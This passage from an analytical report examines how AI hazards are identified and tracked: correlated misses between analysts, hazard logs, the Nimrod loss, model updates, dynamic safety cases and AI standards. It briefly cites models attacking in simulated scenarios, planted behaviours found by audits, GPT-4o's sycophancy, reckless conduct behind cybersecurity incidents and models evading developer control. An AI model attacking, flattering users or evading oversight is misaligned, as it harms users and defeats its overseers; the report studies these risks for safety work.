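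| Test results | An ability for which nobody has written a test | One team designs new tests and studies ordinary use |
| A language model that suggests hazards | Whatever that model tends to overlook | People or a different model search separately |

Rushby's *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* (2006) objects to relying on diverse software partly because the diversity has to extend all the way up the design hierarchy. Two versions of a program will share a fault if both teams work from the same mistaken requirements. Hazard analyses have the same weakness if they share a description of the system or are carried out by the same people, as Carlucci and colleagues' three analyses of a coding agent were.

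### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models make it easy to repeat a search, and repetition can find hazards that a model misses most of the time. In the worked example, ten separate searches would reduce the expected number of missed hard hazards from 18 to about 7 (20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 7). But if the instructions leave out the facts that make a hazard possible, every search may be almost certain to miss it, and repetition won't help.

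Switching to another company's model should help more, but probably less than one might expect, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, including the same published lists of AI risks. A danger that those lists describe badly may be hard for all the models to recognise.

AISI's simulated attack scenarios are recent evidence that models from different companies can share a serious fault. The attack rates were 60% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5's rate was closer to Astra's than to that of the newer Opus 5.5, so the developer was a poor guide to whether two models would share the fault.

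These figures measure how often models misbehave, which may differ from how often they overlook hazards as analysts. The overall rates also don't give the covariance. If the attacks were unrelated, both models would attack in about 0.60 × 0.32 = 19% of paired runs on the same scenario. That could rise to 32% if Astra attacked only in scenarios where Mythos 5 always did, or fall to zero if the two models attacked in different scenarios. Testers need to compare the results scenario by scenario to find the covariance.

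Developers could measure the covariance for analysts by planting flaws in a model, as Anthropic did in its audits. One of its automated agents found seven of ten planted behaviours. Suppose a human team also found seven. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss about one behaviour (10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9), but the true number could be anything from zero to three. If each kind of analyst made several attempts, the developer could estimate each kind's miss rate for each flaw and calculate the covariance, as Littlewood and colleagues did for the signalling faults. The result would apply only to flaws that somebody had thought to plant.

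### Choosing a second search

A second search is most useful when it makes different hazards easy to find than the first search did. For an AI agent, one search might apply guidewords to its payment messages, another might use STPA to analyze the people who supervise it, and a third might have a red team attack the model. These searches are likely to miss different hazards because each examines a different part of the system.

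Miss rates for each class of hazard can help developers choose techniques. Littlewood and colleagues divided the signalling faults into those that involved labels for train routes and all the others. Code readers missed 70% of the label faults and testers missed 29%, while for the other faults the figures were 33% and 55%. From these four rates and the share of faults in each class, they estimated that both techniques would miss 18.8% of faults, close to the 18.9% from the full data. A developer could record similar rates for interface faults, organisational problems and unwanted model behaviour, although these classes might not predict joint misses as well.

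Using different sources of information may matter as much as using different techniques. At the warfarin clinic, investigations and interviews pointed to dangers that two structured workshops had missed. Potts and colleagues therefore recommend combining several methods for anticipating problems with several for studying past ones, and reviewing the boundaries of the analysis as it proceeds.

Teams also need to stay apart until they have written their lists. Sharing early results makes each team better informed but may make the teams more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. Once the lists are written, a developer could bring the teams together to look for hazards that arise from combinations of their findings.

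Every extra analysis takes up more than the analysts' time. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that most of the safeguards recommended in the radiotherapy studies added to the department's workload, and that no study discussed removing a safeguard aimed at a low-ranking failure. If a developer can do only one more search, it would probably learn more by watching how staff actually use the agent than by applying a fourth technique to the same diagram.

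## Can a hazard log keep up with a model that changes after release?

Watching an agent in use improves the hazard list only if somebody adds what the developer learns. Engineers keep this list in a hazard log, which records each hazard with its causes, controls and status for as long as the system exists. The first entries come from techniques such as HAZOP and FMEA, and later ones come from tests, incidents and changes to the system.

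The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010), known as CAP 760, includes a form for airports and air traffic services. Each copy covers one hazard or one of its possible consequences.

| Part of the form | What people enter |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who identified the hazard, by what method, and the date of the first entry |
| Risk | The hazard, its consequence, and how likely and severe that is |
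| Plan | The proposed action, who will carry it out and by when |
| Progress | What that person did, when, and whether the action is complete |
| Status | What the entry is waiting for, or the date when people agreed that it needed no further action |

The dates matter for a safety case because they let a reviewer see how quickly people acted. The Authority's shorter *Hazard Log Template* has columns for hazards, risks and controls but none for when an entry opened or closed. A team using it would need to keep old copies to show how its log had changed.

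### Owners, closures and reviews

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) has one administrator make every change to the log and gives everyone else read-only access. A hazard usually has no single owner, because different people are responsible for its controls. For example, the manufacturer might be responsible for a design change, and the training department for a new lesson for maintenance staff.

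An entry stays open until somebody confirms all the agreed actions are complete. The Ministry also tells teams never to delete an entry. If they decide a hazard is out of scope or not credible, they close the entry and record the reason, so a later reviewer can check whether it still holds.

NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), a guidance note from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, lists modifications, serious accidents, weaknesses in a control, and the end of a set interval as triggers for a review. NOPSEMA wants operators to look for new hazards before they make a change. The Civil Aviation Authority adds slower changes, such as growing traffic at an airport or the loss of experienced staff. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021) requires new hazard identification when people start to use equipment in a significantly different way.

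### What does a live log support?

A well-kept log is evidence that people record new hazards and act on them. It supports the claim that the list catches up with the system over time, but not the claim that the list is complete at release or on any other date.

How far the list lags behind depends on how often new hazards arise and how long they go unnoticed. If both are roughly steady:

hazards missing from the log ≈ new hazards per month × average months before somebody logs them

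If a chemical plant acquires one new hazard every ten months and its staff take five months to notice each one, its log is missing half a hazard on average. If an AI assistant acquires four a month and its developer takes three months to notice each one, its log is missing about 12. Both examples are invented, but they show why diligence that keeps one log nearly up to date can be inadequate where new hazards appear more often.

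A team could estimate the delay by recording when each hazard first became possible as well as when somebody logged it. CAP 760's form has a space only for the date it was logged. The estimate would still be too low, because the average would leave out hazards that nobody has found.

### The Nimrod log

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaked or overflowing fuel had ignited on a hot-air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005 to identify and control such dangers.

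The fire hazard from the duct was already listed as Hazard H73. In his executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both, so the two groups overlap and together cover somewhere between 40% and 70% of the hazards.

BAE Systems did not disclose how much work was unfinished when it handed over the safety case. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. The Ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not.

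A count of identified hazards would have included H73, although nobody had properly assessed it. The analysis also missed the fire risk from an in-flight refuelling modification, which was the most likely source of the fuel. Haddon-Cave thinks a careful safety case would have identified that risk.

The team also missed chances to correct the list. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have helped, but Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that they had no part in the safety case and that very few knew it existed.

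He also repeats safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about safety cases where the only support for the claim that all identified hazards are under control is a reference to the hazard log. A reviewer of such a case should check how many log entries are open, how long they have been open, and whether there is evidence to support closing the others.

### What changes a released model's hazards?

An aircraft's hazards can change as it ages or as engineers modify it, but a released model's can change in more ways, often without any change to its weights.

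| Change | Are the weights new? | How it can affect the hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or permission | No | A wrong reply becomes a wrong action |
| New standing instructions (the system prompt) | No | The model becomes more willing to do something |
| New scaffolding, the software that runs the model | No | The model can remember, retry or work with copies of itself |
| New users or uses | No | Children use an assistant that the developer tested with adults |
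| A newly found ability or way round a safeguard | No | People can now exploit something that was always possible |
| Further training | Yes | The model's tendencies shift in areas unrelated to the training |
| A replacement model | Yes | Abilities, tendencies and responses to safeguards may all differ |

A newly found ability differs from the other changes because the hazard existed before anyone discovered it. The log was therefore incomplete before the discovery, even if the team adds the entry within an hour.

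New weights also affect entries about known hazards, because earlier test results came from a different model. Customers can't rely on the product's name to show that the model has changed. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update changed GPT-4o's behaviour without changing its name.

### One entry, three changes

Take the shop whose assistant can pay refunds. Suppose that in January its log contains this entry:

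- Hazard: the assistant refunds more than the shop owes.
- Controls: the payment service rejects any refund above the price in the order database, and a member of staff must approve refunds above £100.
- Evidence: testers saw no overpayment in 300 conversations.
- Owner of the controls: the payments manager.
- Status: closed.

Three things then happen.

| Month | Change | Response |
|---|---|---|
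| March | The shop lets the assistant edit orders so that it can correct addresses | The manager reopens the entry, because the assistant could now raise the price in the database. The payment service starts checking refunds against the original card payment |
| May | Customers discover that the assistant accepts several false claims for £90 each, on different orders | An accountant notices the losses. The shop sets a daily limit for each customer |
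| July | The developer replaces the model | The limits in the payment service still work, but the 300 test conversations no longer count. The shop repeats them |

The shop could catch the March problem before it caused any loss only if somebody saw that a tool for addresses could affect refunds. This would be easier to see if the log entry listed the assumption behind the control, "the assistant cannot change prices". Anyone adding a tool could then search the log for assumptions the tool would break.

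In May nobody had changed the software, so a review triggered by modifications would not have helped. The shop depended on an accountant noticing a pattern and knowing whom to tell.

The July tests can show whether the new model makes the old mistake, but the new model may also do something the old one never did. Suppose it starts emailing discount codes to angry customers. These are not refunds, so every refund test could pass while the shop lost money. The shop would need to search for hazards again as well as repeat its tests.

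If 120 hazard log entries rely on tests of the model and the developer replaces the model six times a year, the shop has to renew 720 pieces of evidence a year. Software can rerun most of the tests, but somebody still has to decide whether the old tests suit the new model.

### Hazard logs for AI scribes

In England, some health care products that use learned models must already have hazard logs. One example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes applies two existing health software standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the product. Each must keep a hazard log and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the safety work.

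An entry might concern a scribe that leaves an allergy out of the notes. The manufacturer can test how often this happens and improve the software. The hospital can give doctors time to check the draft and find out whether they do. Each organisation knows things the other does not, so it makes sense for both to keep a log.

The arrangement is weaker if the manufacturer builds its scribe on another developer's general-purpose model. That developer may update the model without knowing about the allergy entry, and the hospital may not know about the update. For the logs to keep up, the developer has to tell the manufacturer before the update, and the manufacturer has to tell the hospital. Contracts could require this notice and let the manufacturer keep the old version until it finishes its tests.

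These clinical logs come closer to a traceable history of hazards than any other current practice for learned models, if people keep them as the standards intend. But the standards do not require organisations to publish their logs, so outsiders usually can't measure how quickly entries appeared or how many stayed open.

### System cards and risk reports

Frontier developers publish other kinds of record. A system card, usually published at release, describes a model's abilities, the tests run on it and its safeguards. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. These discuss the company's models together and explain how the models' abilities, the main threats and the safeguards add up to an overall level of risk.

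A system card resembles what the Ministry of Defence calls a hazard log report, a snapshot of the log on a given date. The Ministry's auditors can also open the log itself, but readers of a system card have only the card. They would have to compare several cards to follow one hazard from model to model, which is difficult when the tests and headings change. For example, in earlier documents Anthropic had described milder forms of the recklessness behind the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, but a reader would have had to make the connection.

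Risk reports are closer to a log because Anthropic returns to the same broad risks at intervals. But neither kind of document normally gives each hazard a permanent number, a named owner, an opening date and a reason for closure. If a hazard is missing from the next report, it might be under control, or the writers might have merged it with another or forgotten it. Developers may keep proper logs internally, but outsiders can't use those as evidence.

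Confidentiality limits what outsiders can trace even when they get unusual access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

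METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Developers could similarly publish the number, dates and status of each hazard log entry while keeping sensitive details private. Readers could then see, for example, that an entry had been open for eight months, though they could not judge whether the controls worked.

### How often should a team review its log?

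Reviewing a hazard log at set intervals works well when little changes between reviews. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

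| Time between reviews | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

A team that reviews its log once a year could therefore be relying on judgements about models that managed tasks a tenth as long. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Within that margin, the length of task that models can manage would grow about 8 to 13 times in a year. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

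Benchmark tasks can also misrepresent ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. The shop's assistant may therefore improve more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

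Neither measure counts hazards, and a model with twice the time horizon does not have twice as many. The trend matters most for log entries that a team closed because the model could not do something. For example, Khlaaf and colleagues rated a Codex hazard as improbable based on limits that later models passed.

A team could give such closures an expiry date. Suppose it closes an entry because an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours and the model's time horizon is 10 hours. The horizon needs two doublings to reach 40 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the closure would expire in about 7.2 months.

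The team should reopen the entry well before then. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 4.3 months of growth, so the 7.2 months could be as little as 2.9 months. An attacker who can try many times can also use a model that succeeds less than half the time. A single release can also bring a large improvement, so the team should check these entries at every release as well as on their expiry dates.

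### Safety cases that update automatically

Some researchers want software to do part of this checking. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which engineers monitor a system throughout its life and revise the safety argument when the evidence changes. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapted the idea in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), with a safety case about cyber attacks as the example. They call the revision semi-automated, because people still have to judge what the changes mean.

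The method works roughly as follows:

1. The developer links each claim in the safety case to a measurement, called a safety performance indicator, and sets a limit for it.
2. Software collects the measurements from tests and from ordinary use.
3. If a measurement passes its limit, the software marks the claim, and every claim that depends on it, as needing review.
4. People investigate, then change the system, the argument or both.

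For the shop, the claim might be that overpayments make up less than 0.1% of refunds, and the indicator might be the share of refunds that accountants later reverse. If that share rises to 0.4%, the software reopens the entry immediately rather than at the next quarterly meeting. Links between claims would also have helped in March, when the change to the order database undermined a control elsewhere in the system.

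The indicator would not detect the discount codes, because nobody counts them as refunds. Developers have to choose indicators in advance, so the indicators mostly measure hazards somebody has already identified. The safety case could show no warnings while the model caused a new kind of harm. OpenAI's evaluations missed GPT-4o's sycophancy for a similar reason.

People can also disagree about whether an indicator has passed its limit. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing that research. Anthropic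 said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. Software could not settle this, because both conditions require people to interpret uncertain evidence.

Developers can partly make up for the limits of chosen indicators by counting the incidents and complaints that match no entry in the log. In the shop, the first complaint about discount codes would add to this count even though nobody had planned to measure the codes. A rising count would suggest that the log was falling behind. A low count is harder to interpret, because customers who receive unexpected discounts may rarely complain.

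## What does compliance with a hazard identification standard show about AI risk?

A developer that keeps a hazard log, hires competent analysts and combines several techniques can also ask an auditor to check this work against a published standard. Such an audit could support three claims, which the table applies to the HAZOP of the small plant with the stirred reactor.

| Claim | What the auditor examines | Example |
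|---|---|---|
| The team took the required steps | Worksheets, minutes and signatures | All 84 cells have an entry |
| The team worked competently | Qualifications, interviews and the reasoning behind a sample of entries | The auditor works through ten cells afresh and finds the same causes |
| The team found the hazards that were there | Something the team did not produce, such as another team's list or later accidents | A second team's list has no serious hazard that is missing from this one |

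### A defence procedure that asks for a justification

The UK Ministry of Defence publishes its safety procedures through an online system called ASEMS. *Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021), ASEMS procedure SMP05, requires a project's safety case to justify that the chosen techniques are "sufficient to identify the full range of credible hazards and accidents". A team that held a HAZOP therefore has to explain why HAZOP suits the system and which other techniques make up for its weaknesses, because a record that the HAZOP took place is not enough.

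The techniques have to suit eight sources of hazards, including predictable misuse, interactions between subsystems, failures with a common cause, and management and culture. A HAZOP of the insulin pump's three delivery modes would reveal little about storage or disposal, which are also among the eight, so the author would need another technique for those.

SMP05 describes the goal of hazard identification in several ways that are not equivalent. In one passage, the goal is to maximise the proportion of hazards identified, and in another it is to be confident that the team has found the greatest number. A team can support both by showing that a second technique made the list longer. SMP05 also uses the phrase "the full range", which is a claim of completeness that a longer list doesn't establish. The word "credible" weakens this claim, but it also lets a team dismiss a real hazard as not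 credible, which Baybutt gives as one reason why accidents still happen after hazard analyses.

If the project has an independent safety auditor, the auditor endorses each major update and can check a record of the documents used, the techniques, the people consulted and the hazards found. But SMP05 has no test for whether the techniques were sufficient. Caseley and colleagues compared two defence contractors that both satisfied the Ministry's assessor, although each had missed hazards that the other listed.

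### Should a certificate depend on the process or the product?

Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), in *On Software Certification*, imagine a regulator certifying a baby walker the way regulators certify software, by reading the manufacturer's requirements, design reviews and test plan. Real regulators push the walker against an obstacle and measure the force that tips it over. Wassyng and colleagues find it strange that regulators judge a pacemaker by its development process but test a baby walker directly. They compare certification based on process to a murder trial based only on circumstantial evidence. They argue that a good process gives a statistical guarantee about products in general, not about the one under review.

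Some evidence from nuclear power supports their view. In *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, Guerra and Hinde describe assessments of off-the-shelf digital devices, such as temperature sensors, for use in nuclear plants. Many of these devices have certificates under IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems with four levels of integrity. They report significant weaknesses in the development of systems certified to level 3, the second highest, and know of no demonstration that compliance leads to the corresponding integrity in software. They don't say how many certified devices had such weaknesses, so this shows that a certificate can mislead but not how often.

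They also use a simple model that helps to explain why the same certificate can mean different things. Each stage of development introduces faults, and each check removes a share of those that remain. Suppose programmers introduce 10 faults per thousand lines of code, and three successive checks catch 50%, 60% and 70% of the faults that reach them. The number left per thousand lines is:

10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

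A device with 2,000 lines of code would have about one fault left, and a device with 200,000 lines about 120, even though both manufacturers did the same checks. The verification requirements in IEC 61508 do not depend on the amount of code. Hazard identification probably has a similar problem, since a workshop of fixed length covers much more of a refund tool than of a general-purpose assistant.

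Testing the product does not remove the need to identify hazards, however, and Wassyng and colleagues' own example shows why. The two early stability tests measured what it took to tip a walker at an obstacle and when a child leaned over. These tests would have been useless for finding out whether a baby would fall down the stairs. Somebody had to think of stairs before anyone could write a test for them. (Canada eventually banned baby walkers. The product tests helped Health Canada to reach that decision, because they showed that the walkers were well made and that the problem was more fundamental.)

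Wassyng and colleagues still give the process some role in certification. They want agreement on which documents a developer must produce, so that certifiers can examine those documents and the product itself. When Ontario's power company redesigned the software that shuts down its Darlington nuclear station, it asked the regulator to comment on the planned documents in advance, and licensing went much more smoothly than it had for the original software. Parnas, who had advised the regulator on the original, thinks a promise to "simply examine the product" is "doomed to failure". He wants certification to begin with a good, well-documented design, which developers of a learned model do not have for its behaviour.

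Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, takes a middle position. Some engineers think compliance is enough, although there is no consensus among the standards. Others rely on a safety case and ignore the experience that standards contain. Kelly considers it sensible to combine the two, and analyses where confidence is won and lost using "4+1" principles, which Hawkins, Habli and Kelly treat as the core of any software safety justification. Engineers should:

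- define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's hazards;
- preserve the intent of those requirements throughout the design;
- show that the software satisfies them;
- identify and control hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces;
- establish confidence in all this in proportion to the risk (the "+1").

If engineers miss a hazard of the whole system, they will not write a requirement for it. They can then preserve and satisfy every requirement they wrote without controlling that hazard. Behaviour that development introduces is especially hard to identify in learned models.

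The value of a standard also depends on how fast its field changes. Rushby writes in *Scientific Certification* that prescribed processes work well in stable fields, where they preserve lessons and good practice, but less well for new problems and methods. The aviation software standard went through several versions as engineers learned more. AI standards have to cover systems whose abilities may change considerably between editions.

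### What do AI standards require?

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts a general risk management standard to AI. It advises organisations to identify sources of risk, possible events and their consequences. An annex lists common sources of risk, such as a complex environment or a high level of automation. The standard is guidance, so organisations do not get certificates for meeting it.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and auditors can certify compliance. The organisation must design its risk assessment process so that repeated assessments can produce consistent, valid and comparable results. An auditor could test this by having two groups assess the same system. The two hospital teams in Shebl's study would probably have failed this test. But an auditor may accept a written method and a rating scale as sufficient evidence.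 The certificate covers the management system and does not show that the organisation found the hazards of any particular model.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Engineers derive safety requirements for the vehicle using standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, then work out how errors in an AI component could violate those requirements. This gives them something definite to search for. But if the vehicle analysis missed a hazard, the AI component has no requirement that addresses it.

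In the European Union, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one harmonised AI standard so far. That standard covers quality management and entered into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

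The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists the standard's publication date as 30 March 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft itself, comes from two European standards organisations and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It divides risk identification into the system's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable misuse, its characteristics related to risk, and then the hazards and the situations in which they could cause harm, with example hazards in an annex. Providers must set criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels.

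The draft defines the "state of the art" as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which is not necessarily the latest research. This is a reasonable basis for a legal duty, since companies can't be expected to act on every preliminary result, but it doesn't cover newly discovered hazards. A company that fine-tuned a model in early 2025 could have followed accepted practice without testing for emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had only just reported.

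The draft has a clause titled "Completeness of risk control". The medical device standard ISO 14971, from which the draft takes one of its definitions, has a clause with the same title. Under that clause, manufacturers check that they have considered the risks from all the hazardous situations they have *identified*. If the European clause works the same way, a provider could comply with it even if important hazards were missing from its hazard list.

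### The EU code of practice and SB 53

The EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the European Commission had not requested one. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They commit to a risk management framework meant to ensure that the systemic risks from their models "are acceptable", as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

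The code has the most detailed requirements for identifying risks of any instrument for frontier models discussed here. Signatories must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

They must also list other risks that could be systemic, starting from broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must go through the risk management process before major decisions, such as releasing a model or significantly updating it.

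METR (2025) drew on the code to write a template for a company framework. The template goes beyond checking known categories by including open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". But, as with red teaming, somebody has to decide when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies make such decisions without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

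The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for managing risk and to describe in their frameworks how they allocate it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These requirements should help with the gaps in responsibility that Carlucci and colleagues found in public documents. An auditor can easily check that somebody holds each responsibility, but not whether that person will recognise an unfamiliar hazard.

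California's SB 53 depends more on what each company decides to promise. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says that developers must publish a framework describing how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The bill's digest on CalMatters adds that large developers must describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". They don't have to use a particular method to search for risks. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

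SB 53 also limits which risks count as catastrophic. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers some reason to keep their published promises. The threat of penalties may also discourage precise promises, because it is easier to show that a company skipped one cell of a promised 884-cell HAZOP than that it broke a vague promise of "expert review".

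| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who can act if a company does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | The certifier, which can withdraw the certificate |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Mainly customers, through contracts |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | Nobody yet |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties behind it are enforceable | The European Commission's AI Office |
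| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | California's Attorney General, through civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster (2025) explain |

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Following the code of practice does not give a developer the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

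### Which risks do developers fix in advance?

Frontier developers' own frameworks also start from a few categories. The table compares versions from 2025. Anthropic has since moved to version 3 of its policy, with the regular risk reports described earlier.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research and development | Biological and chemical risks; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
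| How a category can be added | The company investigates further capabilities, such as cyber operations, and can set new thresholds | A risk can move up from a list of research categories if it meets five criteria | The company can add capability levels as it identifies new routes to severe harm |
| How the company looks for risks | Threat modelling and expert judgement | Internal research and outside advice | Analysis of the main foreseeable routes to severe harm |

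The bottom row describes sources of ideas more than search methods. None of these frameworks sets out a pattern that an outsider could check cell by cell.

OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk show why its main categories are not a hazard list. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria make sense for choosing a few risks that deserve strict thresholds, but they exclude any hazard that nobody yet knows how to measure, however serious. They would probably have excluded GPT-4o's sycophancy too, since OpenAI reserves "severe" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

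The company frameworks and the EU code largely agree on which risk categories to include. This agreement is weak evidence that the categories are complete, because the developers took part in consultations on the code and now adjust their own practices to it. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, describes how OpenAI adjusted its practices shortly before enforcement began.

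### A compliant developer and a million water heaters

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that can control household appliances. The company signs the EU code and takes its duties seriously.

| Requirement | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Consider the four specified risks | It tests for all four, and the results are below its limits |
| List other possible systemic risks | Twelve experts spend three days on a list of 60 risks, including attackers who use the model against the electricity grid |
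| Look for unexpected behaviour | Testers hold 20,000 open-ended conversations and investigate anything odd |
| Assign responsibilities | It names someone for each of the four |
| Publish a framework and follow it | An outside auditor confirms that it did |

After the release, a million customers in one country ask the assistant to heat their water when electricity is cheapest. The price falls at midnight, so the assistant switches on all the heaters at midnight. If each heater uses 3 kilowatts, demand rises within seconds by:

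1,000,000 × 3 kW = 3 GW

This is about the output of two large nuclear reactors. The grid cannot respond quickly enough, and some areas lose power.

The assistant did what each customer asked, and nobody attacked anything. The 20,000 conversations would not have revealed the problem, because testers judged them one at a time and the hazard arises only when many customers make the same request. The experts had considered the grid only as a target for attackers. An electricity engineer might have spotted the hazard immediately. Britain already requires new home car chargers to start after a random delay, partly to avoid this kind of surge.

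The auditor could truthfully have reported that the company took the required steps competently. The incident also falls outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, even if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, because it did not arise in any of the ways the definition lists.

### What compliance is good for

A defender of standards could point out that the company's records are useful after the blackout. Investigators can see from them that the workshop considered the grid only as a target and that no electricity engineer attended. They can then add "many copies of the assistant do the same thing at once" to the list of risks that every developer must consider. Without the records, the company could claim that it had discussed the surge and judged it improbable, and nobody could disprove it.

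Records also let people challenge an omission before an accident. If the records show that a company consulted nobody from the industries that will use its product, a regulator can ask why. Martino Lena's taxonomy would help, because a decision to stop testing after 20,000 conversations is easier to question once the company has stated it.

Standards can also raise the minimum level of testing. A rule requiring companies to test for every undesirable behaviour on their lists before release would probably have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy in time, and an auditor could check compliance in an afternoon. For known hazards, simple requirements like this may prevent more harm than a sophisticated search.

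There is less reason to think that a rule requiring hazard analysis makes the analyses thorough. Kaszniak found serious omissions in the analyses at American process plants despite such a rule. ASEMS warns that the absence of a systematic analysis can create "an illusion of safety". A certificate for a poor analysis could also create that illusion, and perhaps a stronger one.

The quality of the minimum that a standard sets depends on who writes the standard and how easily others can correct it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, the organisations can skip the final vote and put off dealing with comments until the next version. If a reader noticed that the draft omitted a type of hazard, it might therefore be added only after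 the first version was in use. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made.

### A requirement that tests results

A standard could require the blind comparison, proposed earlier, of two teams' hazard lists. This would give the auditor evidence of what the teams found as well as what they did. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a process that can give consistent results when assessments are repeated, so certifiers could start by asking for one repeat assessment.

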